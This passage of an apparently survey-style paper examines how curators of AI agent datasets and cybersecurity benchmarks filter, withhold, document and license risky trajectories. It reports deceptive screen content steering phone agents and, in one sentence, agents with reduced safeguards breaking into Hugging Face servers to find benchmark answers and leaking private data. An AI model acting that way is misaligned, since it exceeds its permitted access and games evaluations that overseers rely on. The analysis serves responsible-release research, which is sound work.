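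Lin and colleagues set some limits in advance. In the prompts that generate follow-up tasks, they exclude anything that requires logging in, switching accounts or changing permissions, as well as messaging, emailing, and posting or sharing on social media. But these rules apply only to the tasks that the model proposes, and the random exploration still sometimes leads to login pages. The researchers delete the trajectories in which that happens.

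Their reason is privacy, since a recording of someone signing in could expose a password. They acknowledge that the dataset therefore can't cover tasks that require a login, and they list better handling of logins as future work. They don't report how many trajectories they deleted, so the size of the gap is unknown.

In practice, this privacy rule excludes email, banking, social media and most online shopping, because they depend on an account. These are the services where spam, fraud and unauthorised actions take place. A team that wanted only to protect privacy could have kept tasks on them by using temporary accounts, as Lu and colleagues did for GUI Odyssey.

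The rule also leaves in some material that a curator concerned about misuse might remove. During the random exploration, the agent sometimes switched on airplane mode or cut off an app's network access, which interrupted later recordings. Lin and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that reduces their usable data, but changing a device's settings without permission is also close to the misuse that Mu and colleagues warn about. A login filter would not catch these changes, because an agent can open the settings of an unlocked phone without seeing a login page.

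Deleting after collection lets the curator examine what the agent did as well as what someone asked it to do, which is a clear advantage over the other methods. It is also affordable when agents do the recording. Lin and colleagues put the average cost of a usable trajectory at between 4 and 62 US cents, depending on how many tasks it links together, so throwing away 10,000 of the most expensive kind would waste about $6,000. Deleting recordings made by people wastes more labor, since each GroundCUA task took the annotators 60 to 90 minutes, including quality checks.

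Most deletions at this stage are meant to improve quality rather than safety. Trabucco and colleagues, for instance, kept only trajectories that a language model judged with full confidence to be successful, that had at least three actions, and that ran into no server errors, blocks or CAPTCHAs. This left 7,463 of roughly 150,000 attempts. None of these rules screens for harm, so a harmful trajectory would stay in as long as the agent completed its task.

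### Harmful tasks in harmless software

A curator who labels only the software will approve some harmful tasks, like the fraudulent invoice written in Word, and exclude many harmless ones.

In one GUI-ReWalk trajectory, the agent opens the phone's settings, finds the medical details for emergencies, types "Penicillin Allergy" and saves the entry. Lin and colleagues present this as a rare but sensible task, and it is sensible for the phone's owner. On somebody else's phone, the same steps would falsify information that a doctor might rely on, but the recording would look identical.

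MacAgentBench is based on chores that include organising an inbox, which might involve moving all messages from a bank into a folder. An intruder who has taken over the account could do the same to keep the owner from noticing the bank's warnings.

InSTA goes further than labelling the software by restricting tasks as well as sites. It allows Amazon, but only for tasks that retrieve information, which excludes writing fake reviews and buying things with a stolen card. The task rule probably protects against misuse better than the judgement about the site does. However, retrieving information can also be part of an attack. The task "Find the names and job titles of the finance team" needs no login, changes nothing and would pass on most company websites. Either a salesperson or someone preparing fraudulent emails to the team might ask for that list.

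Combining applications creates a further problem. Looking up a colleague's name in a browser is harmless, and so is writing a letter in a word processor, but together they can produce a convincing forgery. MacAgentBench has 140 tasks that span several applications, and GUI-ReWalk links tasks across apps by design. Approving each application separately doesn't settle whether the combination is acceptable. (GUI-360° mostly avoids the problem, since its feasibility filters remove tasks that need a second program.)

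Curators can just as easily exclude too much. A cautious curator might exclude Bitwarden because it stores passwords, which would also remove the benign task of replacing a weak password with a strong one. Excluding the command line would remove hacking tools, but also the means of renaming a folder of photos. Each such exclusion leaves researchers with data that covers fewer applications and tasks.

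Application labels are still useful because they take little effort to assign, anyone can verify them, and they carry some information about the task. For example, a random task in an email program is more likely to be useful for spam than a random task in a slide editor. Labels work best for a narrow set of programs with limited functions, and worst for browsers and terminals, where the program's name indicates almost nothing about the task.

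Screening individual tasks would catch more. Some warning signs are visible in a recording, such as sending a message, moving money or changing a password. A language model could flag those steps for review, much as the Fara-7B team made its agent stop before purchases. The allergy entry and the bank messages would still be difficult to screen, because they are harmful when the owner hasn't consented, and a recording made in a sandbox has no real owner.

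## What cybersecurity projects release and what they withhold

Researchers who study whether agents can break into software can't leave out the hazardous activity, the way a curator of everyday software can leave out a password manager, because that activity is what they want to measure. Several cybersecurity teams instead publish the environments and scoring software, and withhold some or all of the records of what the agents did.

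A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what a program should prevent. An exploit is a program or series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a code change that removes the flaw. Most of the projects in this section are benchmarks rather than training sets, but every run of an agent on a benchmark produces a trajectory that other people could train on.

### MobileCybench

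*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tests how well five coding agents find vulnerabilities in 13 open-source Android apps, some with more than 10 million downloads. Each agent submits an exploit, which the benchmark's software replays on a clean copy of the app. The software then runs a set of probes, each of which automatically checks whether one of the app's security rules still holds. For example, only the official app for Home Assistant, a home-automation system, should be able to report the phone's location to the server. The probe for this rule compares the recorded location with the original one, so it can detect a violation without containing instructions for causing one.

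While building and running the benchmark, the team found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. It notified the maintainers of each affected app. By the time of the paper, maintainers had confirmed 12 of the vulnerabilities and patched 7 of those 12.

Zhang and colleagues release the harness, the 13 app environments and all 495 probes. They also release five "reference vulnerabilities" for flaws that were already public. Each pairs a version of an app that has the flaw with a version that doesn't, and the harness replays successful exploits on both to identify which flaw an agent used. The team withholds the other 18 reference vulnerabilities, which come from its own discoveries, and will add them as their fixes ship. It also withholds the agents' exploits and run logs because, it says, these would give an attacker a working exploit against the app versions it tested.

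Zhang and colleagues had the logs of 500 MobileCybench runs and chose not to publish them. Privacy and side effects can't explain that choice, because the agents attacked only copies of the apps that the team hosted itself, with no real users, and the apps' licences allow redistribution. MobileCybench is therefore a clearer case of withholding to prevent misuse than GUI-360°, whose creators may never have planned to record anything beyond office software.

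Their stated reason applies to some of those logs more than others. In 124 runs, the exploit triggered at least one probe. The probes detected no exploit in the other 376 runs, so most of the logs from those runs presumably contain no working exploit, although an agent may have come close to a discovery before it failed. The team could have reviewed and released some of these logs, but the review would have taken considerable effort.

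### The case for release in Cybench and BountyBench

Zhang and colleagues write that they followed *Cybench* (2024) and *BountyBench* (2025) both in how they weighed the decision and in choosing to release. Andy Zhang is the first author of all three papers, so the group is largely following its own precedent.

*Cybench* is a benchmark of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants solve security puzzles to find a hidden string of text. The team acknowledged that attackers could use its agent and that publishing it might speed up the development of stronger ones, but it published the code and data anyway. It expected the agent to have a similar balance of benefits and risks to Metasploit and other open-source tools that test systems for weaknesses, which security professionals rely on and attackers can also use. The team also reasoned that one more release would add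 little danger because comparable agents and benchmarks were already public. It added that governments considering regulation needed evidence of what agents could do, and that other researchers needed the code and data to reproduce the results.

One of the team's reassurances is out of date. In 2024 it could point out that the risk was limited because agents failed at difficult tasks. Without hints, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In 2026, an agent in MobileCybench found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in Home Assistant, an app with more than a million downloads. Zhang and colleagues also note that Mozilla credited an Anthropic model with finding 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

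The argument about evidence has held up better. *BountyBench* later noted that government AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used *Cybench* to assess models. But an institute testing a new model needs the tasks and scoring software much more than it needs recordings of other agents' successful attacks, so this argument supports MobileCybench's partial release about as well as a full one.

*BountyBench* covers 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real software systems. Each vulnerability had earned a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a flaw). The paper repeats the earlier reasons for release and adds that its benchmark also tests patching, which favours defenders. Its results support this last argument only for some agents. OpenAI's Codex tool with the o3 model patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. In a simpler setup, the same model patched 35% and exploited 37.5%.

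The two earlier projects also published more than MobileCybench does. The *Cybench* paper includes a log for every task, and the *BountyBench* paper prints some of the agents' exploit scripts. Both projects used flaws that were already public, since competition organisers had posted detailed solutions to the puzzles and the bounty reports were online. Most of the flaws in MobileCybench were new, so the same group has good reason to be more careful with the logs.

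### Waiting for a fix

Security researchers usually give developers time to patch a flaw before publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. MobileCybench applies this practice to a benchmark. The advantage over leaving out an application permanently is that the restriction ends with a specific event, which outsiders can check.

The wait could still be long. Zhang and colleagues report that agents now find vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them. Submissions to bug bounty platforms have more than doubled since early 2026, and some programmes have paused payments, including that of Nextcloud, whose Talk app is part of the benchmark. A fix also protects only the people who install it.

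The team promises to publish the reference vulnerabilities once they are fixed, but sets no date for the exploits and logs. One possible reason, which the team doesn't give, is that the logs could still help train other agents after a patch. A patch makes a particular exploit useless, but the logs also show how an agent explored unfamiliar software, tested its ideas and recovered from mistakes. Another agent could learn these skills and apply them to a different flaw.

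Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, withhold much more. They compared how well agents attack and repair software in five nonpublic environments. Some contained real flaws that the researchers had reported privately but the developers had not yet fixed. They released only anonymised outcomes, scripts that recompute the paper's tables, and a list of file fingerprints. Source code, exploit instructions, patches and raw trajectories stay private until disclosure is complete. In the tables, the researchers also replace the names of weakness types in the nonpublic environments with labels such as "Group 1".

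They withhold patches, even though patches are defensive, because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. In one round they examined closely, the defending agent blocked the original exploit, but the attacking agent then read the patch and succeeded with a different attack.

Heldt and colleagues give a second reason, unrelated to attackers. If tasks and solutions are public, future models may see them in training or look them up during a test, and the benchmark would then measure recall instead of skill. This problem, called contamination, remains after every flaw has been fixed, so a team concerned about it has a reason to withhold solutions for as long as it wants to use the benchmark.

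Secrecy on this scale makes the results harder to check. Anyone can recompute the published figures, but rerunning the tests or reading the agents' trajectories requires controlled access, which Heldt and colleagues invite researchers to request. Agents claimed to have completely repaired the software in 12 of the scored records from the nonpublic environments, but nine of those repairs received less than full marks. Safety researchers would probably want to know whether the agents had misunderstood their own tests or ignored them, and an outsider would need the trajectories to find out.

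### RangeFactory's attack trajectories

For *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 simulated company networks in which an agent has to get through three vulnerable machines in succession. They collected 5,541 trajectories in these networks. The agent had a guide to the vulnerabilities in 1,148 of the trajectories, and the rest are unguided attempts by Kimi K3, the strongest of the four models they tested. About half of the 5,541 trajectories reach the final target. The paper presents the collection as possible training data for future attack agents, although the team didn't train one.

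The team used only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, isolated networks and invented credentials, so they have no unpublished flaws to protect, but they still treat the trajectories as sensitive. Their impact statement places complete trajectories and exploit guides under a "controlled, research-only policy", separate from the material for evaluating agents. The appendix is more cautious and requires a security review of raw trajectories, which the team may then redact or withhold. The stated reason is that raw logs can contain sensitive operational details.

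This is stricter than the *BountyBench* team's approach, although both projects rely on public flaws. The difference may be justified, because a recording of an agent moving through a whole network is closer to a real intrusion than a script for one flaw, and thousands of such recordings are far more useful for training than a few examples in an appendix. Jiang and colleagues don't make this argument, however. Their policy also omits the reviewers, the criteria and the people who would qualify for access, so it is hard to predict how much of the collection other researchers will receive.

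The team could, in principle, review each trajectory, publish the harmless ones and withhold the rest, but this would be a lot of work. When Kimi K3 was told which vulnerabilities to look for, its median run contained 138 tool calls, so the whole collection probably contains more than half a million actions. A language model could do much of the screening, with the same risk of missing cases that curators face when they screen websites.

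### Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

Two projects from August 2025 aimed to produce training data from public security competitions. The same five researchers, most of them at Amazon Web Services, carried out both.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) created trajectories without running an agent on any real system. It started from writeups, in which contestants explain how they solved a challenge. A language model then played both the contestant and the computer, producing a plausible record of the commands and responses. After training on 9,464 of these trajectories, the open model Qwen3-32B solved 33.4% of the tasks in three benchmarks, up from 22.0%.

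In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used working environments instead. They converted 658 challenges from a public archive at Arizona State University into isolated containers, had agents attempt them, and kept 486 successful trajectories. Trained on about a twentieth as much data, the same model reached 31.9%.

Both papers acknowledge that their work makes it easier to train capable hacking agents. They conclude that open research, combined with safeguards, strengthens security overall, but they don't specify the safeguards. The CTF-Dojo team promised to release the source code and the data-processing pipeline.

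The code repositories let users produce the data themselves. Ecosyste.ms' *Cyber-Zero*, an index entry that reproduces the project's README, lists software for generating trajectories, corrected versions of three benchmarks and a program for running agents on them. *Training Software Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, the README in a copy of the CTF-Dojo repository, gives instructions for downloading the competition archive, building the environments and recording trajectories. Neither README lists a download for the original trajectories or the trained models. Both projects use a licence that prohibits commercial use.

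Zhuo and colleagues may have left the trajectories out because they were concerned about misuse, because contestants own the writeups, or because they considered the code sufficient. Their ethics statements don't mention withholding anything, so there isn't enough evidence to count the omission as a safety measure.

### The seven releases compared

| Project | Released | Withheld or not listed | Stated reason |
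|---|---|---|---|
| *Cybench* | Agent, tasks and data, with a log for each task in the paper | Nothing mentioned | Similar to existing security tools; little added risk; evidence for policy; reproducibility |
| *BountyBench* | Benchmark, with some exploit scripts in the paper | Nothing mentioned | The same reasons, plus the benefit of patching to defenders |
| MobileCybench, by Zhang and colleagues | Harness, 13 app environments, 495 probes, 5 reference vulnerabilities | Exploits and run logs; 18 reference vulnerabilities until fixes ship | The withheld material would give attackers working exploits |
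| RangeFactory, by Jiang and colleagues | Planned: environment descriptions and evaluation data | Exploit materials, guides and raw trajectories, subject to security review | Sensitive operational details |
| Nonpublic vulnerabilities, by Heldt and colleagues | Anonymised outcomes and analysis scripts | Source code, exploit instructions, patches and raw trajectories, with controlled access on request | Misuse, premature disclosure and contamination |
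| Cyber-Zero, by Zhuo and colleagues | Code for generating trajectories, corrected benchmarks, agent software | No trajectories or trained models listed | Open research; none given for the missing items |
| CTF-Dojo, by Zhuo and colleagues | Code for building the environments and preparing the data | No trajectories or trained models listed | Open research; none given for the missing items |

These teams publish trajectories less often than any other artefact. MobileCybench and the study of nonpublic vulnerabilities withhold them, RangeFactory restricts them, and the repositories for Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo don't list them. Trajectories are also the most useful artefact for training, because a developer can fine-tune a model on successful ones straight away but can use an environment for fine-tuning only after somebody has run a capable agent in it. In CTF-Dojo, fewer than 500 trajectories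 were enough to raise the model's score by almost ten percentage points.

### Recreating the withheld trajectories

The same result suggests that withholding a small collection offers limited protection, because a determined team can produce its own. Anyone can run an agent in the MobileCybench environments, where the probes automatically identify successful attempts. Each run takes at most two hours. Even without the source code, the five agents triggered a probe in 28.8% of the combinations of app and attack setting, with two attempts at each. The apps are also public, so somebody could look for flaws in them without the benchmark, but they would not have the probes to check which attempts worked.

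The companies that run the models create another obstacle. Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.0%, even though Anthropic had given Zhang and colleagues special access for security work. They saw no refusals in the available transcripts of the other three agents. The weakest of these three, based on GLM-5.2, still found 6 of the 19 vulnerabilities that the agents found in total.

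Cyber-Zero needed only public writeups and a language model, not environments or recorded attacks. Its gains were smaller on professional-level challenges than on educational ones, and none of its models solved more than a fifth of the tasks in *Cybench*. Invented recordings may therefore be a poor substitute for real ones in difficult cases, where withholding matters most.

GUI-360° has a similar weakness, because it promises to release its collection pipeline too. The cybersecurity teams have a stronger reason to accept it, since nobody else could test new models on the same tasks if they withheld the environments as well. Withholding the trajectories still means that an outsider needs time, money and some expertise to generate similar ones, and it avoids handing over ready-made exploits for flaws that developers haven't fixed.

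Withholding files works only while they stay private, and agents can now threaten that. Heldt and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face servers while looking for solutions to a benchmark. The agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

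## How the restriction is documented

The cybersecurity teams mostly list what they withhold and explain why. Curators of everyday computer-use data often record much less, so readers can't tell whether a team left out an application for safety, for convenience or by accident. Curators can record these decisions in an ethics statement, a conference checklist, a dataset card or machine-readable metadata.

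### Where curators can record the decision

| Place | What the curator provides | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Free text about risks and precautions, usually near the end of the paper | Reviewers, then readers of the paper |
| Conference checklist | Short answers to fixed questions, each with a justification | Reviewers, while they assess the paper |
| Dataset card | Contents, intended uses, limits and licence, on the download page | People who are about to use the data |
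| Machine-readable metadata | Standard fields, such as the licence and file format | Search engines and download tools |

The ethics statement gives authors the most freedom. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, makes the statement optional, limits it to a page, and sets no fixed list of points to cover. A team can therefore mention that it excluded risky scenarios without naming them, as Mu and colleagues did for GUI-360°.

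Dataset cards developed from a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The datasheet would describe the dataset's purpose, its contents, how it was collected and which uses to avoid. The dataset's creators would also answer whether it is a sample from a larger set and whether they removed anything, and those two answers would reveal a context restriction.

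A card is easy to update, unlike a published paper. On the card for *GUIDE*, a benchmark based on recordings of people using software, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) promise to add more videos as each one passes a privacy review. The card also links to a form for reporting phone numbers, faces or other personal details that the review missed. A curator worried about misuse could collect reports of harmful tasks in the same way.

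Metadata is the least developed of the four for documenting the restriction. Since 2025, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has required dataset papers in its datasets track to include metadata in a format called Croissant. Croissant mainly describes the files in a release. An extension adds fields for limitations and intended uses, but curators fill these in with prose, so a program can't easily find every dataset that leaves out email, for example.

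### The NeurIPS safeguards question

NeurIPS also has authors complete a checklist of sixteen questions, answering each with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Question 11 is about safeguards for the "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Its examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets.

In the accompanying guidance, "not applicable" means the paper poses no such risks. Authors who release high-risk models should add safeguards, such as usage guidelines, limits on access or safety filters. Authors who release scraped datasets should describe how they avoided including unsafe images.

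Agent trajectories don't fit this guidance well. They aren't a model, and their risk comes from the actions they teach, not from unsafe images.

The question also doesn't make clear how a curator who has restricted the data should answer. Suppose a team records tasks in twenty programs and publishes only those from the three safest. It could honestly answer either "yes", because leaving out seventeen programs was a safeguard, or "not applicable", because the remaining data no longer carries a high risk. A team that never thought about misuse might also choose "not applicable", and readers couldn't tell the two teams apart from that answer alone.

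Question 10, on broader impacts, is more relevant to curators of agent training data. It covers positive and negative effects on society, and its guidance lists fake profiles as a possible harm and gated release as a possible remedy. But it asks only whether the paper discusses such effects, so authors don't have to explain what they left out.

### Three answers

Three papers on interface agents show how differently authors interpret the safeguards question. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) released 5,318 recorded tasks from 392 websites and desktop applications to test how agents handle pop-ups, lost connections and other disruptions. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict what a phone's screen will show after an agent acts. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deceptive on-screen content can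 steer a phone agent towards a particular product or hotel.

| Paper | Answer | Justification | Main concern addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Robust, by Yang and colleagues | Not applicable | The applications are publicly accessible, and the data contains no sensitive content or private user information | Privacy |
| Mobile world models, by Xu and colleagues | Not applicable | The paper releases no high-risk pretrained models or large scraped datasets | Type of release |
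| DIBench, by Hu and colleagues | Yes | The team altered only screenshots, published nothing on live platforms, made no transactions and collected no private data; the release is for measurement and defence research | Side effects and privacy |

The justification for GUI-Robust doesn't address misuse by other people. Public access to an application shows little about what an agent could do there, since anyone can open the sign-up page of a social network. The absence of private information protects only the people in the recordings.

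Yang and colleagues could have given a justification more relevant to misuse than public access. Some of the GUI-Robust tasks involve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and an agent that could solve them would be useful for creating accounts in bulk. But they describe CAPTCHAs as something an agent can't solve on its own and include an action for requesting human help, so the data probably doesn't teach agents to get past them.

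The team's answer on broader impacts is weaker still. The team answers "yes" to the question about positive and negative effects, but its justification includes only benefits, such as less work for people and better accessibility. A reviewer who looked only at the "yes" would assume the paper discussed possible harms.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues warn that stronger phone agents could lead to unintended automation on other companies' apps, expose private information or take irreversible actions. They recommend that agents ask users to confirm sensitive operations. Their answer of "not applicable" is still defensible, because a risk can be real without being high, and NeurIPS doesn't define "high".

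Timing is a bigger problem with their checklist. They state that the paper introduces no new datasets or released models, yet the title page lists both a dataset and a model. This is probably because, according to another answer, the team had not released its processed data when it submitted the paper but planned to do so on publication. Authors complete the checklist at submission, so an accurate answer can be out of date by the time anyone downloads the data. A dataset card written at release would avoid this.

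DIBench gives the most informative account, but most of its safeguards concern how Hu and colleagues ran the study. For commercial apps such as Amazon and Booking, they edited saved screenshots and never uploaded deceptive listings. This protected real shoppers and sellers during the research, but it doesn't limit what others can do with the 36,672 altered test cases.

Those test cases could be of some use to an attacker. In one setup with commercial apps, the deceptive content steered the agent to the chosen target in 52.2% of runs. The attacks use only material that an ordinary user could publish on a platform, such as titles and images, so a dishonest seller could copy the wording into a real listing. Hu and colleagues write that the release isn't for "one-click attack deployment", and an edited screenshot can't attack a live app by itself. But their answer includes neither access limits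 nor a filter, two of the measures that NeurIPS suggests for high-risk models.

Developers need realistic attacks to test their defences, which is a reasonable argument for releasing this material openly. The answer would be more useful if it included that reason explicitly. In its current form, it would lead a reader who counts "yes" answers to mistake precautions taken during a study for limits on a release.

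### Similar data, different statements

GUI-Robust and GUI-360° both contain instructions, screenshots, and the clicks and typing that complete a task. GUI-360° covers only three office programs but warns of unauthorised manipulation of systems, while GUI-Robust covers 392 websites and applications and treats the safeguards question as inapplicable.

Differences between the datasets explain some of this. GUI-Robust is a test set, and the training split of GUI-360° alone has more than twice as many successful trajectories. But the GUI-Robust recordings include the correct action at each step, so a developer could also train on them. If broader coverage makes misuse easier, there is at least as much reason to discuss misuse in GUI-Robust.

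The form of the documentation probably matters too. An ethics statement gives authors an open space to name risks, whereas the checklist lets them skip the subject if they don't judge the risk to be high. Mu and colleagues never claim that their data carries a high risk, so if they had filled in the same checklist, they might have answered "not applicable" and the apparent disagreement would have disappeared.

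Two papers are too few to show how common such inconsistencies are, but they do show that a misuse statement is a poor measure of a dataset's risk. Whether a paper includes one depends heavily on its authors and on the form they had to complete. For the same reason, searching papers for these statements is an unreliable way to count context restrictions. The search would find GUI-360°, whose creators may have left nothing out, and miss a team that dropped its banking tasks without saying so.

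### Two fuller records

*GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents a restriction in much more detail. The benchmark uses recordings from real phone and desktop software to test whether models can recognise private information on an agent's screen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divide the data as follows.

| Part | Trajectories | Screenshots | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings, public part | 121 | 2,002 | Yes |
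| Real recordings, private part | 120 | 2,078 | No |
| Trajectories with AI-generated screens | 390 | 8,587 | Yes |

The team withholds the private part because some of its tasks involve personal information that isn't public. In the public part, it replaces the account holder's name with "Tim Bench" and phone and ID numbers with random digits. Where necessary, it also replaces screenshots of private chats with AI-generated ones.

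Outsiders can still have a model tested on the private part by giving the team access to it through an API. The team runs a fixed test and returns only overall scores. Whoever operates the model must agree not to keep the screenshots or train on them, and the team's policy is not to run the test without adequate guarantees. Under the policy, the team should also log each test, including the model's version, the submission time and the reasons for any failures.

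The most useful part of the documentation is a list of tasks that includes the withheld ones. The list gives each task's wording, its applications and the number of private items on its screens, so a reader can question individual decisions. For example, the team withholds a task that searches for the song "love story" on YouTube Music, although it marked nothing on those screens as high-risk. It publishes a task that opens the chat history in Claude and continues the first conversation, despite marking 15 items there as high-risk.

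The team may have had good reasons to withhold some harmless tasks. It anonymised the public recordings, so privacy may have been one reason, and it uses the private part as a hidden test set, which would be another. The nearly equal sizes of the two parts also suggest that privacy wasn't the only consideration. Without the list, nobody outside the team could have asked why harmless tasks were withheld.

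In *MaskClaw*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present software that decides whether an agent may send a screenshot to a remote model. They test it on P-GUI-Evo, a benchmark of 832 examples with reconstructed screens and invented personal details. The benchmark's dataset card, printed in the paper's appendix, rules out uses such as workplace surveillance, identity verification, and training systems to expose private information. It also describes the release as "deliberately narrower than the internal experimental workspace".

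That admission is valuable because it shows that the public files are only part of what the team has. GUI-360° has no comparable statement.

The P-GUI-Evo card is more a plan for withholding material than a record of what the team withheld. It says the team should withhold any image with real accounts, credentials, QR codes or identity documents, but not whether any such images exist. There may be none, since Zhao and colleagues report that the benchmark uses no real user logs or private chats. The card also doesn't say whether the team will release the screenshots at all. A short list of what the team withheld, with a count and a reason for each type of material, would answer these questions.

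### What a checkable record would contain

A record of a context restriction is checkable if an outsider could use it to find a mistake. To be checkable, it needs six entries: the contexts the curator considered, the rule for excluding some of them, the reason for the rule, the number of items removed, the error rate of the screening, and who made the decision. The table applies these entries to GUIGuard-Bench, whose team was mainly concerned with privacy, but they would also suit a restriction meant to prevent misuse.

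| Entry | What the curator should provide | What GUIGuard-Bench provides |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate contexts | Every program, site or type of task considered, including rejected ones | A list of recorded tasks, public and private, and examples of apps that the team simulated instead of recording |
| Exclusion rule | A test that somebody else could apply | Tasks with non-public personal information, but no threshold |
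| Reason | Misuse, privacy, side effects, licensing or convenience | Privacy, along with the use of the private part as a hidden test |
| Number removed | A count for each rule | 120 trajectories with 2,078 screenshots |
| Screening error rate | Results of checks on both accepted and rejected items | Two tests of the privacy labels |
| Who decided | The people responsible and any outside review | Annotators and a senior reviewer for the labels; the release policy names nobody for the public–private split |

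The entry on candidate contexts is the one most often missing from other datasets. Wang and colleagues explain that they considered chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat, but used AI-generated screens for chat scenarios because of privacy concerns and the cost of setting up realistic accounts.

The reason should be specific because it determines when the restriction can end. A curator who excluded an app over licensing, for example, could add it once its owner gives permission.

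Error rates are harder to report. For GUIGuard-Bench, ten annotators independently labelled the same small set of tasks, and their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team also covered every marked private item in the public recordings with a black box and had two models look for anything still readable. One model recovered 6.6% of the items and the other 1.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute these leaks mainly to text and small screen elements that the annotators had missed and that were therefore left uncovered.

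These figures probably understate the number of missed items. The test compares what a model recovers with the items that annotators marked, so a name that the annotators overlooked everywhere wouldn't count as a leak. Both tests also concern the labels on individual screenshots and don't measure how often the team put a task in the wrong part of the dataset.

A curator who screens for misuse could estimate the error rate by having people review a random sample of the accepted trajectories. If they find no harmful ones among n trajectories, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 would put the rate below about 1%. A training set the size of GUI-360°'s (13,750 trajectories) could then still contain almost 140 harmful ones. The curator should also review a sample of rejected items to find out how much harmless data the rule removed.

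Most of this record would take little work to produce, because many teams already count what their quality filters remove. Xu and colleagues, for example, report that removing duplicates and poor-quality data reduced 263,071 recorded screen changes from five existing datasets to 102,615. Mu and colleagues give percentages for each of their five feasibility filters. A curator could add a line for items removed because of possible misuse, even if the number is zero.

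A detailed record could occasionally cause harm, for example by naming apps with unpatched flaws. A security team could first publish only counts and general reasons, then add the names once the flaws are fixed. The danger is small for ordinary software, since people already know, for example, that email programs can send spam.

The record would work best on the dataset card, with the counts and reasons repeated in the metadata. People see the card when they download the data, and the curator can correct it if someone reports an error. The paper's ethics statement could then explain the reasoning and refer to the card. A checklist question on whether the authors excluded any data because of possible misuse would also distinguish teams that restricted their data from teams that had nothing to restrict.

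## How the restriction is enforced after release

A curator who leaves email out of a dataset has nothing to enforce after release, because nobody can download recordings that the curator never published. The omission requires no maintenance. It keeps email data from fraudsters, but also from legitimate researchers, such as a university team studying how agents handle phishing emails.

Limits on how people use published data are much harder to maintain than limits on what the data contains. Once somebody has the files, the curator depends on a licence, a sign-up page or a signed agreement, and on someone noticing when a user ignores the terms. GUI-360° has both kinds of limit. It covers only certain programs, which requires no enforcement after release. Mu and colleagues also intend the data to be used solely for academic research, but users can disregard that.

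### From open licences to signed agreements

| Tool | What users have to do | What the curator learns about them |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notice | Nothing |
| Non-commercial licence, such as CC BY-NC 4.0 | Credit the creators and avoid commercial use | Nothing |
| Research-only licence | Use the data only for research | Nothing |
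| Ban on named uses | Avoid the listed uses, such as surveillance | Nothing |
| Click-through gate | Log in, accept conditions and share contact details | Contact details, usually unverified |
| Approval with a data use agreement | Apply for access and sign a contract | Identity and stated purpose |

A permissive licence allows almost any use, so it suits a curator who believes that the choice of applications has already removed the danger.

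Non-commercial licences restrict commercial use, which only partly overlaps with harmful use. A company that trained an agent on the data to sell fake reviews would breach CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons licence, but someone who trained one to flood a forum with abuse for free would not. A research-only licence covers both cases, but a research group could still train a model on the data and publish the model openly, and strangers could then use it for other purposes.

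Some licences ban specific uses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites the Responsible AI Licences, which extend ordinary open-source terms with bans on uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation. The licence for AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests to agents, instead combines the MIT terms with a clause that limits use to improving the safety and security of AI systems.

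That clause addresses misuse more directly than a ban on commercial use does, but "improving safety" is broad enough to include building stronger attacks to test defences, and those attacks could also work on real targets. The clause is also easy to lose, because anyone who copies the data and labels it simply "MIT" leaves out the only part of the licence that restricts what people do with it.

GUIDE released 67.5 hours of screen recordings from 120 demonstrations by novice users behind a click-through gate on Hugging Face. Someone with bad intentions could get through with a throwaway email address. The gate is more useful for reaching honest users, for example to ask them to delete a recording that contains someone's phone number.

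Approval with a data use agreement is the strictest tool in the table. Reviewing applicants takes staff time for as long as the dataset is available, which may be why teams mostly use it for small amounts of sensitive material.

### Tiered access in ProAgentBench and DigitalCoach

A curator can apply different tools to different parts of one dataset. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded volunteers, mostly students, during more than 500 hours of ordinary computer work, with a screenshot every second. It uses the data to test assistants that offer help before the user asks. *DIGITAL COACH* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recorded 72 sessions in which an expert taught a novice to use a program such as Excel or Blender.

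| | ProAgentBench | DigitalCoach |
|---|---|---|
| Broad release | De-identified screenshots, derived features and summaries of events | De-identified transcripts, annotations and task information |
| Tighter control | Raw screenshots | Voice recordings, screen recordings and file snapshots |
| Condition for the controlled part | Approval and a signed data use agreement | For voice recordings, a promise not to share them and to delete them on request; for the rest, research use under the dataset's terms |
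| Excluded uses | Re-identifying people, commercial applications, monitoring or profiling users | Systems that identify, profile, surveil, evaluate or make consequential decisions about participants |

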